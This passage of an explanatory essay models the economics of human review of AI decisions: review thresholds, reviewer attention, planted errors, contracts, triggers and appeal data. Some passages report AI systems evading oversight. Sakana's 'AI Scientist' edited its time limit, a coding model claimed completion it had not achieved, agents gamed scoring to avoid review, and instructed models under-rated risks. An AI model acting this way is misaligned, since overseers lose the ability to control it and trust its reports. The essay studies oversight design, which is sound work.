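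A secret threshold is the cheapest remedy but probably the one that stops working soonest, because the vendor usually learns which of its claims were reviewed. If it sends 1,000 claims with scores spread evenly between 0 and 20%, it can work out a fixed threshold to within a few hundredths of a percentage point in one day. A random threshold doesn't need to be secret, since the vendor gains nothing by knowing the range. But a random threshold doesn't help with miscalibration. In the example of the new policy type, the misread claims have honest scores of 2% and would still go unreviewed.

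Scoring rules work much better if the overseer also cancels the gain from avoiding a flag. The insurance company could pay its vendor $5 for every flagged claim, so the vendor no longer cares which claims go to review. Even a small penalty for inaccurate scores would then be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea after giving their agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. With the Brier penalty alone, 75.3% of agents crossed the cut-off, compared with 2.1% when the mechanism also took back the benefit of being selected. A version that also charged agents for the value of the answers they displaced reduced this to 0.8%.

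This remedy requires the overseer to know what avoiding a flag is worth. In simulations where agents always maximised their payoff and the estimate of that benefit was off by only 5%, compensation alone reproduced the honest selection about 15% of the time, and adding the extra charge raised this to 46.5%. The overseer also needs to know whether decisions were right in order to apply the penalty. If the overseer audits only a tenth of them, each audited result has to count ten times as much to keep the average incentive the same. In the two settings the researchers studied, this made the payments 15 and 30 times as variable as under full auditing.

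An overseer that applies a scoring rule in training instead of in a contract avoids the problem of payments, but the model may not learn the behaviour that the rule rewards most. In a side experiment, Agarwal and colleagues trained a programming model on its own, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. A model that maximised its expected score would answer whenever it had more than a 10% chance of being right, but the trained model abstained on 97.5% of tasks. A claims system that behaved this way would hide nothing from the reviewers, but it would send them nearly all of its 1,000 daily claims.

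## What if the human reviewer misses errors or stops looking?

So far, a reviewer who examined a wrong decision always noticed the error. Real reviewers miss some. If *d* is the detection probability, meaning the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong decision notices the error, a review prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *H* instead of *p* × *H*. It is then worth its cost *c* only when

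*p* > *c* / (*d* × *H*)

If the insurance company's reviewers catch four errors in five, its threshold rises from 10% to 12.5%, and daily reviews fall from 500 to 375.

### Why worse reviewers should review less

A company whose reviewers miss errors has reason to order fewer reviews, because each review prevents less loss for the same price. If reviewers catch every error, reviewing a claim with an 11% chance of error prevents an average loss of $22. With *d* at 0.8, it prevents $17.60, which is less than the review costs.

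| Detection probability | Threshold | Reviews a day | Errors that get through | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 500 | 25 | $15,000 |
| 90% | 11.1% | 444 | 38 | $16,444 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 375 | 51 | $17,750 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 167 | 82 | $19,667 |
| 50% | 20% | 0 | 100 | $20,000 |

When detection falls from 100% to 80%, about 26 more errors a day get through. Reviewers overlook 12 of them, and the other 14 are in claims that the company no longer reviews. If the company kept the 10% threshold, 40 errors a day would get through, but the daily cost would be $18,000. Reviewing less saves the company $250 a day, but 11 more customers get a wrong decision.

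A second reviewer rarely solves the problem. Suppose a reviewer approves a claim that had a 20% chance of error, the highest in the example. The chance that the claim is wrong is now below 5%, so another $20 review would prevent a loss of less than $8 on average. Paying for one careful review is better. A $25 review that never misses an error gives the same 12.5% threshold as a $20 review that misses one in five, but it lowers the total daily cost from $17,750 to $17,188.

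Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they overturned 2% of the correct decisions they saw, and each mistake cost $200, the threshold would rise further, to 14.6%, and the company would review only 268 claims.

### When detection depends on the caseload

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but reviewers with more cases have less time for each. Suppose the insurance company has a fixed team that catches 95% of the errors in the claims it reviews when it reviews 250 a day, 80% at 375 and 65% at 500. If the team reviews the riskiest claims first, it catches about 42 errors a day at 250 reviews and 49 at 375. At 500 it still catches about 49, because the errors it finds in the extra 125 claims only offset the additional ones it misses in the first 375.

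Of these three caseloads, 250 claims costs the least, with a threshold of 15%. A manager who saw the team catching 95% of errors and put that figure into the formula would set the threshold at 10.5% and send the team 474 claims. The manager's mistake would be to count only what a review finds in its own claim and ignore the attention it takes from the other claims. Similarly, a case in Saketos and colleagues' queue delays the ones behind it.

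Catalini and colleagues expect the share of AI work that people can verify to approach zero eventually, as the work outgrows people's capacity to check it. An organisation that responds by giving each reviewer more cases can still report that a person looked at every case.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch 80% of them, so four get through. A better system makes only 10, but the reviewers, who now hardly ever find anything, catch half, so five get through. In the model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people put in less effort as the AI improves, and a high-performing algorithm can produce worse combined results than a weaker one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports some experimental support for the loss of effort.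 In an online fact-checking task, people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction, even though they generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

Flagging helps here because it concentrates the errors. The 375 claims above the 12.5% threshold are wrong 16% of the time, so reviewers find errors every day. But when errors are very costly, a company has to review decisions that are almost always right. If an error cost $20,000 and the system's error probabilities ran from 0 to 1%, the company would review 875 claims out of 1,000, and only about five of them would be wrong.

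### What it costs to keep a reviewer attentive

Like the vendor, a reviewer has information the company lacks, in this case how carefully they read each claim. Suppose careful reading takes effort that the reviewer values at $2 per claim and catches 80% of errors, while approving at a glance takes no effort and catches none. The company eventually learns whether each final decision was right and pays a bonus for each correct one. Careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by only 0.8 × *p*, because it makes no difference when the AI was already right. The bonus must therefore be at least $2 / (0.8 × *p*) to make careful reading worthwhile for the reviewer.

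| Reviewed decisions that are wrong | Bonus needed for each correct final decision |
|---|---|
| 15% | $17 |
| 5% | $50 |
| 1% | $250 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 |

Nearly every final decision is right, so the reviewer nearly always gets paid. At a 1% error rate, the company pays almost $250 per claim for $2 of effort.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, they conclude that an organisation may rationally delay adopting a better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Any of these choices may be rational even when people and AI working together would produce the best results. The problem is smaller when an AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people then know where to look.

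Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If the bonus is proportional to accuracy and the reviewer cares only about average pay, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a large prize for a perfect month, random spot checks or comparisons with other reviewers, do not remove the problem as long as pay depends only on whether final answers are right. The payment still grows without limit as errors disappear, but the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, this minimum doubles for a reviewer who cares only about average pay, while 1/*p* grows a hundredfold.

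These results don't cover a bounty for each error that a reviewer catches. At a 1% error rate, the bounty would also have to be $250, but the company would pay it on only 0.8% of claims, or $2 per claim on average. This would solve the problem for a reviewer who cares only about average pay. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer would earn $2,500 once in every 1,250 claims and nothing in between. Most people would want extra pay for such an irregular income. Some would also conclude, after a few weeks without finding an error, that there were none to find.

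Firms may decide that careful work is no longer worth paying for. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models this by assuming that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for careful work. Suppose a successful task is worth $500 to a firm. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker $20 of effort, while passable work succeeds 90% of the time and costs $15. The firm can't see effort and can't pay less than zero, so it must pay $50 per success to induce careful work, which leaves it $450. If AI cuts the two effort costs to $18 and $8, the necessary payment doubles to $100, and careful work leaves the firm only $400. The firm does better to pay $8 for passable work, which leaves it $442 on average. Although AI has made both kinds of work easier, the firm's profit has fallen by $8 and the worker has lost a $30 surplus.

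### Planting errors for the reviewer to find

An organisation can add mistakes to its AI's output, even though it can't control how often the AI makes real ones. Yin and colleagues propose turning a small share of tasks into "sentinels", where the AI deliberately gives an answer the organisation knows is wrong. The reviewer earns a bonus for correcting it.

If 5% of a reviewer's cases are planted errors, careful reading raises the chance of a bonus by 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percentage points. A $50 bonus therefore adds an expected $2 per case, enough to cover the $2 of effort, whether the AI's real error rate is 5% or one in a million. The company would pay an average of $2 per case in bonuses, or $800 a day for a reviewer who handles 400 cases. It would also pay $400 for the time spent on the 20 planted cases.

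Many data-labelling platforms already include questions with known answers. These don't resolve the paradox if the AI answers them correctly, because a reviewer who approves everything will pass. Planted errors work because a reviewer who approves one always fails the check.

The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's correct outputs or reusing errors that people have already caught. Altering outputs is easy to do on a large scale but may produce unnatural mistakes. Reused errors look natural but may be in short supply. An insurer also has to make sure that any planted error the reviewer misses never reaches the customer.

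The company can also use planted errors to estimate the detection probability *d*, which it needs for its threshold. After 400 planted errors, which would take 20 working days in this example, it would know *d* to within about four percentage points. The estimate will be too high if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

The idea of testing a monitor with deliberate violations predates current AI systems. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) examines how to motivate someone whose observations are both private and costly to make. An earlier version of the article uses the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still won't count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On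 those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Ann's arrangement fixes a weakness that planted errors would have at the insurance company. Yin and colleagues consider labelling tasks, where the reviewer must supply the right answer to get the bonus. A claims reviewer who only approves or rejects could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. So the company also needs to plant claims it knows are right and pay the reviewer for approving them.

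Rahman works out the payments for a worker and a monitor. Suppose looking costs the monitor 1 and a share *v* of cases are deliberate violations that test the monitor. The monitor receives 1/*v* for correctly reporting a violation and 1/(1 − *v*) for correctly reporting no violation. Always giving the same answer then earns 1 on average. Looking earns 2 but costs 1, which leaves the monitor with the same amount, so slightly higher payments would make looking the better choice. If 10% of cases are violations, the payments are 10 and about 1.11. At 1%, the payment for correctly reporting a violation is 100, so an employer with a limited budget can't make the tests extremely rare.

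Rahman points to similar arrangements, such as US airport security adding images of bombs to X-ray screens, or shops hiring people to pose as customers. When a worker deliberately commits a violation, the work they would have done is lost. With AI, less is lost because software can produce a wrong claim decision with almost no work.

The scheme fails if someone tells the monitor which cases are tests. A vendor that both runs the AI and employs the reviewers could easily do this, so the company should plant the errors itself and keep the list from the vendor and the reviewers. Adding more layers of monitors may not help. Strulovici's *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021) studies guardians who watch one another and can strike corrupt bargains with their neighbours. If the guardians have no ethical motives, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited.

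### When the worker decides whether to check

In many offices, no one assigns reviews. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to an AI and check. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution. Doing the task by hand takes between 0 and 5 units of effort, depending on the worker's efficiency, while using the AI takes none. Checking as hard as possible takes 1 unit, but workers differ in how many errors they find with that effort.

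Handing over a task without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 units from this drop, so a worker who would spend more than 1.4 units of effort doing the task by hand prefers to delegate it unchecked. The institution loses 2.6 units from the same drop. Because it counts only 30% of the worker's effort as its own loss, it saves at most 1.5 units when the worker delegates, so unchecked delegation always leaves it worse off than manual work.

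The table applies the model to five workers. The last two columns show what each one is worth to the institution.

| Cost of the task by hand | AI errors caught at full effort | What the worker does | Success rate | Value without AI | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 17% | Works by hand | 75% | 7.10 | 7.10 |
| 1.45 | 17% | Delegates, doesn't check | 65% | 7.07 | 4.90 |
| 1.00 | 40% | Works by hand | 75% | 7.20 | 7.20 |
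| 1.00 | 42% | Delegates and checks | 74.3% | 7.20 | 7.05 |
| 1.00 | 64% | Delegates and checks | 80.5% | 7.20 | 8.63 |

The top two workers are almost identical, but one does everything by hand and the other passes on the AI's work unread. The switch from one behavior to the other is sudden because each delegated task brings the same gain or loss, so a worker who gains from delegating one task gains from delegating all of them. If relying on AI became more awkward the more a worker did it, some would delegate only part of their work and the change would be smoother.

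The third and fourth workers differ only slightly in their skill at checking, yet the better checker does worse work for the institution. That worker is just skilled enough to find delegating to the AI worthwhile, but still misses most of its errors. Delegation benefits both the worker and the institution only when the worker checks considerably better, as the fifth does.

A better AI can also make results worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, delegating without checking costs an employee only 0.7 units. An employee who is poor at checking, and for whom doing the task by hand costs 1 unit, will then pass on the AI's output instead. The task's success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the employee's value to the institution falls from 7.20 to 6.20.

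Huang and colleagues find that paying workers directly for checking leads more of them to check and reduces these losses, but the institution has to observe how hard they check. Planting errors would be one way to measure this. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success has mixed effects, because it costs the institution money even when it doesn't change their behavior.

They also fit the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. Assisted readings took about a third less time. The researchers infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. This estimate illustrates the method but tells us little about clinicians, because the gap between 39.5% and 36.8% is one case out of 38.

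### How well people check the work of AI agents

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows the user its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with such agents.

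In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any point. Working with the agent, they got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

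The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan won't show that error.

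In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original on the same tasks. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original and 77% with the new interface, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Judging from the reported figures, participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface helped them work slightly faster, but it also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

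If the insurance company's reviewers also caught 13 errors in 24, its threshold would be about 18.5%, and it would review only 77 of its 1,000 daily claims. Because 24 judgments is a small sample, the true detection rate could easily be as low as 35% or as high as 70%. The study's conditions were also unusually favourable for catching errors in some ways. Half of the answers were wrong, the participants knew that their job was to find errors, and they had about five minutes per answer. Several said they wouldn't take as much trouble in everyday life.

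### What a 97% approval rate shows

The numbers are much larger for coding agents. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

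Anthropic thinks many people approve requests without reading them, but an approval rate can't establish this alone, because it also depends on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, and someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. A rate of 97% could come from a user who catches every dangerous request and rejects 2% of the safe ones for other reasons, or from a user who rejects 3% of requests at random. The increase from 93% to 97% doesn't show that people have become less careful either, since the agent may have started making better requests.

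The approval rate also leaves out requests that users never see. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake.

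To measure how many dangerous requests people catch, researchers have to plant some. For an Anthropic coding study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, which is direct evidence that detection falls as the caseload grows.

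Anthropic published these results to support a product change that lets an automated classifier take over most approvals. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed, so people protecting their own work may do better. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and it is hard to explain the decline within a session by low stakes alone.

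The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 that it let through. The classifier may share some of the agent's weaknesses, but human review adds little protection against this if the reviewers aren't paying attention.

A careful person might catch many more. In a separate test on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The threshold formula supports this even for inattentive reviewers. If a command could do $1 million of damage and reading the prompt takes 50 cents' worth of time, a person who catches only 5% of dangerous commands should still review it when the chance of danger is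 above one in 100,000. Keeping such prompts rare would also help people catch more than 5%.

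## Who or what should trigger a review?

If reviewers notice less as their caseload grows, an organisation has to choose carefully which decisions they see. In the insurance example, that choice has mostly depended on the score the system gives its own decisions, with some random audits. A failed test, the size of the claim or a customer complaint could also trigger a review.

| Trigger | What it draws on | What a flag brings to the party behind it | What it misses |
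|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own report | The system's estimate of its own errors | Usually a loss, such as the vendor's $5 | Confident mistakes and hidden doubts |
| An outside signal, such as a failed test | A check that someone else designed | Nothing, if the system can't alter the check | Errors the check doesn't cover |
| A fixed rule on stakes | The harm an error could do | Nothing | Errors on small cases |
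| An objection by the person affected | That person's knowledge of their own case | A chance of a better decision, at the cost of time and effort | Errors in the person's favour, and people who don't object |

Suppose the system reads an expired policy and refuses a valid $5,000 claim with 98% confidence. A rule that sends only low-confidence decisions to a reviewer would miss this mistake. A program that compares the policy's dates with the date of the loss would catch it, and a rule that sends every refusal above $1,000 to a reviewer would give someone the chance to catch it. The customer, who has the current policy, knows that the refusal is wrong but has to complain to get it reviewed.

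### Which results to investigate

A system's own signal that it has finished can be worthless as a trigger for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in every attempt, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

The AI system must not be able to change the outside signal that triggers a review. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes Sakana AI's test of its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer who relied on that limit to flag slow runs could have missed them.

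Accountants have long studied outside signals. One is a variance, the difference between a factory's costs and its budget, which head office can pay to investigate. *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems* (Baiman and Demski, 1980) examines which results head office should investigate if it can't see how hard the manager worked. In this model, the manager makes no report. Head office sees the result for free, but the result depends on luck as well as effort. An investigation adds a second piece of evidence, and the manager's pay can depend on both the result and that evidence.

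In another article from the same year, Baiman and Demski (1980) show that investigating selected variances can motivate a manager. They also find that the best policy is much subtler than in models with a single decision-maker, where nobody has to be motivated. *Variance analysis and linear contracts in agencies with distorted performance measures* (Budde, 2007) summarises the basic requirement in this line of work that an investigation must add information about the manager's action beyond what the overall result reveals.

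Which results head office should investigate depends on what it costs to put the manager's pay at risk. If pay depends on the findings, a manager who dislikes risk wants compensation for the gamble. A manager with logarithmic utility cares about percentage changes in pay. Suppose the findings have to move pay up or down by about 10% to motivate the manager. After a bad result that would otherwise pay $20,000, the manager has an equal chance of getting $22,103 or $18,097. The manager values this gamble exactly as much as a certain $20,000, but it costs the firm $20,100 on average. After a good result that would otherwise pay $60,000, the same motivation costs the firm an extra $300 instead of $100, so head office should investigate the bad results.

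*Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* (Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné, 2002) generalises Baiman and Demski's theorem and shows that the policy depends on the manager's attitude to risk. If the manager's utility is the square root of pay, the gamble costs the same after any result, so it matters what share of results head office investigates, but not which ones. If the manager minds risk less than that, the firm should investigate the good results, at least within the standard family of utility functions.

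In the square-root case, the firm's expected cost is

a fixed amount + 1/(*I*<sub>X</sub> + *M* × *I*<sub>Y</sub>) + *K* × *M*

Here *M* is the share of results investigated and *K* is the cost of an investigation. *I*<sub>X</sub> and *I*<sub>Y</sub> measure how much the free result and the investigation reveal about effort. Investigating more results reduces the middle term because better evidence lets the firm motivate the manager with less risk. If *I*<sub>X</sub> and *I*<sub>Y</sub> are both 1, the firm investigates everything when *K* is at most 0.25, 41% of results when *K* is 0.5, and nothing when *K* is 1 or more. If the free result is twice as informative, the firm investigates nothing when *K* is 0.25 or more, so a good free test can replace a paid review.

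Several related models favour investigating bad results. *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (Dye, 1986) finds that in a variety of contexts the principal should investigate if and only if output falls below a critical level, even though it could investigate at random. In *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* (1992), the principal also decides how much to spend on each investigation, and the best amount falls as the result improves. But *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems* (Young, 1986) identifies cases where the principal should investigate both unusually bad and good results. According to *Ranking Contingent Monitoring Systems* (Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné, 2007), the principal has to balance incentives against downside risk, because investigating a bad result adds to the agent's risk when pay is already low.

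The resulting rule resembles Townsend's threshold but doesn't rely on an honest report. It assumes that the agent dislikes risk, which may not be true of a large AI vendor with thousands of customers.

### Paying for a second opinion

*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies a provider that is indifferent to risk. A customer pays the provider to generate code but can't see which AI model it uses, so the provider is tempted to use a cheaper one. The customer can compile the code, which costs almost nothing and gives a coarse signal, and can then pay a skilled person to inspect it. The contract states which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case. The customer can withhold payment but can't fine the provider.

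*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers, develops this model further. An example in both papers shows how inspection can consume all the gains. A good model costs the provider $1 to run and produces work worth $2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing and produces worthless work. The free signal is the same for both, but a $1 inspection reveals which model the provider used. To get the good model, the customer has to pay the provider at least $1 and the inspector $1, which leaves nothing. If the two sides could trust each other, they would have $1 to share.

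If the inspection cost 40 cents, the customer would keep 60 cents. A better free signal would also help. If the good model always passes a free test and the bad one passes a quarter of the time, the customer can pay $1.33 for a pass and inspect nothing. The good model earns the provider 33 cents after costs, and the bad one earns the same on average, so the provider has no reason to switch. The customer keeps 67 cents. Inspecting every pass would let the customer pay only $1, so it is worthwhile only if an inspection costs less than 33 cents.

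Saig and colleagues prove that a customer needs to inspect only a few kinds of signal. If the provider can choose among three models, some optimal contract has the customer inspect at most three kinds, however many there are. They also show that the customer can drop any inspection that never leads to a payment, because paying nothing without inspecting would motivate the provider just as well. This argument applies only to inspections meant to motivate the provider. A reviewer of insurance claims also corrects errors, which can justify an inspection that has no effect on the vendor's pay.

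A promising signal can justify a review, as can a sign of trouble. Saig and colleagues tested the model on data from AlpacaEval, which compares AI answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or the more expensive GPT-4o, and the free signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters. The best contract paid 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it. It sent short answers to a human judge and paid 47 cents for those the judge preferred to the reference. GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so a short answer was a promising sign that needed confirmation.

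This contract left the customer with $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than the best contract whose inspections didn't depend on the signal. The gain depends on the researchers' assumption that an answer better than the reference is worth $2. A provider would soon learn to shorten its answers, but the human judge protects the customer against bad short answers.

In a second experiment, on fixing software bugs, the free signal was the result of two tests, and an inspection meant running eight more. When the extra tests cost little, the best contract required them after the code passed both of the first two. When they cost more, it required them only after the code failed both, which happens less often than passing both if the model solves most tasks. At a still higher cost, it required no extra tests.

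### Rules based on stakes

A fixed rule on stakes selects decisions for review by how much damage an error could do, regardless of how likely an error is. Suppose an error costs the insurance company $100 on half of its 1,000 daily claims and $300 on the other half, with error probabilities still spread evenly from 0 to 20%. The company can tell the two groups apart by the size of the claim.

| Rule | Reviews a day | Total daily cost |
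|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | $20,000 |
| Review every large claim | 500 | $15,000 |
| Review every claim with an honest score above 10% | 500 | $15,000 |
| Use honest scores and claim size together | 333 | $13,333 |

Choosing claims for review by size saves as much as using a score threshold when the vendor scores honestly, and three quarters of what the company could save by using both size and scores. If the vendor scores every claim as safe, both rules that use scores lead to no reviews and cost $20,000, while the size rule still costs $15,000. However, the size rule misses all the errors on small claims, about 50 a day.

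The size of a claim is easy to observe, but in other settings someone or something has to judge the stakes. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for medical safety questions in which language models act as nurses, physicians and specialists in three tiers. Each model rates the risk of a case as low, medium, high or critical, gives its confidence in that rating, and recommends whether to pass the case up. A case moves up when any model in the tier recommends it or the tier agrees on it, although the tier above can reject the case. The system can also request a human clinician.

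The system's requests for a clinician often came with high confidence. When it requested one with confidence above 90%, it had usually rated the case as high or critical risk. The confidence score refers to the risk rating, so a score of 95% can mean that a case is very likely dangerous, which is a good reason to involve a doctor. A rule that requested review only when confidence was low would have missed these cases.

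But the models rate the risk themselves, so this is still self-report. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when some models have instructions to rate risks as low and avoid passing cases up. Safety scores fell as the share of such models grew, but stayed higher than in two comparison systems. In another test, removing the models in the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and placing the most capable models there worked almost as well as using them in every tier. The first party to look at a case strongly influences what the others see.

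A hospital could make the trigger more reliable by basing it on facts that don't depend on the models' ratings. For example, it could send every dose change for certain drugs to a pharmacist, however safe the models rate the change.

### The legal right to object

The remaining trigger is an objection by the person affected. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive information.

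The United Kingdom loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

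Both laws give organisations a reason to add a person to the process, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. The UK Act addresses this with a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an AI agent effectively only if they understand it, can see what it does and have enough control to step in. Jarmak adds a practical test of whether a reviewer's rejection prevents the action or is only recorded.

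Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override or stop a system and to stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The article doesn't specify which decisions a person should review or give the people affected a right to a review. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

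The data protection rights partly solve the commitment problem, because an insurer has to examine a customer's objection even if the review costs more than the insurer expects to gain from it. But the insurer owes this review only to customers who ask for it.

### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Figures from American health insurance show how often people ask for a review. Private Medicare Advantage plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. These plans often require a doctor to get approval before treating a patient. According to the health research organisation KFF, they ruled on nearly 53 million such requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. The insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

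These figures don't show how many of the denials were automated. Federal rules require a doctor or another suitable health professional to review a request before a plan denies it as medically unnecessary, and the published data don't include what software recommended. A 2024 US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed to the increase, but doesn't prove it. The appeals are therefore evidence about how well objections work as a trigger, but only weak evidence about the accuracy of AI.

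Appeal results are also weak evidence about the accuracy of denials in general. Appeals overturned 9.3% of all denials. If everyone had appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 9.3%, if nobody else had a good case, to 97.8%, if everybody else did. The appeals data alone can't narrow this range, because people are more likely to appeal when they expect to win.

The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth overlook this difference. They allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and infer from this that nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care, has a 90% error rate. The company says it doesn't use the program to make coverage decisions.

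Random samples give a better estimate of the error rate than appeals do. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported on a random sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Expert reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A high share of appeals can succeed even at this error rate. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and 93 of the wrongly denied patients appeal, along with 22 of the correctly denied ones. If every appeal gets the correct answer, 81% of them succeed, even though 87% of the denials were right.

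The two figures also measure somewhat different things. An appeal can succeed because a doctor sends in a document that was missing the first time, and the insurer's original decision may have been reasonable given what it had. An appeal can also fail when the denial was wrong.

### Who doesn't object

In the example of 1,000 denials, 37 patients with a wrong denial never appeal. Some may not know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, most insured adults didn't know they had a legal right to appeal. Others accept a refusal they don't understand, or are too ill to appeal. If an automated system never shows someone a job advertisement, that person doesn't even know there was a decision. Patients do better when someone else also gains from an appeal, such as a hospital that will be paid for the treatment and has staff who write appeals every day.

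For those who know their rights, an objection still takes effort. Suppose it takes a customer of the insurance company three hours to find the documents, write a letter and wait on the phone, and the customer values the time at $20 an hour. Objecting is worthwhile only if

chance of success × amount at stake > $60

A customer will object to a refused $200 claim only if the chance of success seems higher than 30%. For a $5,000 claim, a 1.2% chance is enough, and a customer won't object to a refused $50 claim even if success seems certain.

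This is a threshold for review, like the company's 10%, but nobody chose it. It results from the length of a form, the wording of a letter and the number of people answering the phone. In this example it is three times the company's threshold for a $200 error, so a customer who sees a 20% chance that the refusal is wrong does not ask for a review, even though the company would want one. The threshold also varies between people for reasons unrelated to errors. Someone who has trouble reading official letters might need ten hours instead of three, which raises the threshold to 100%.

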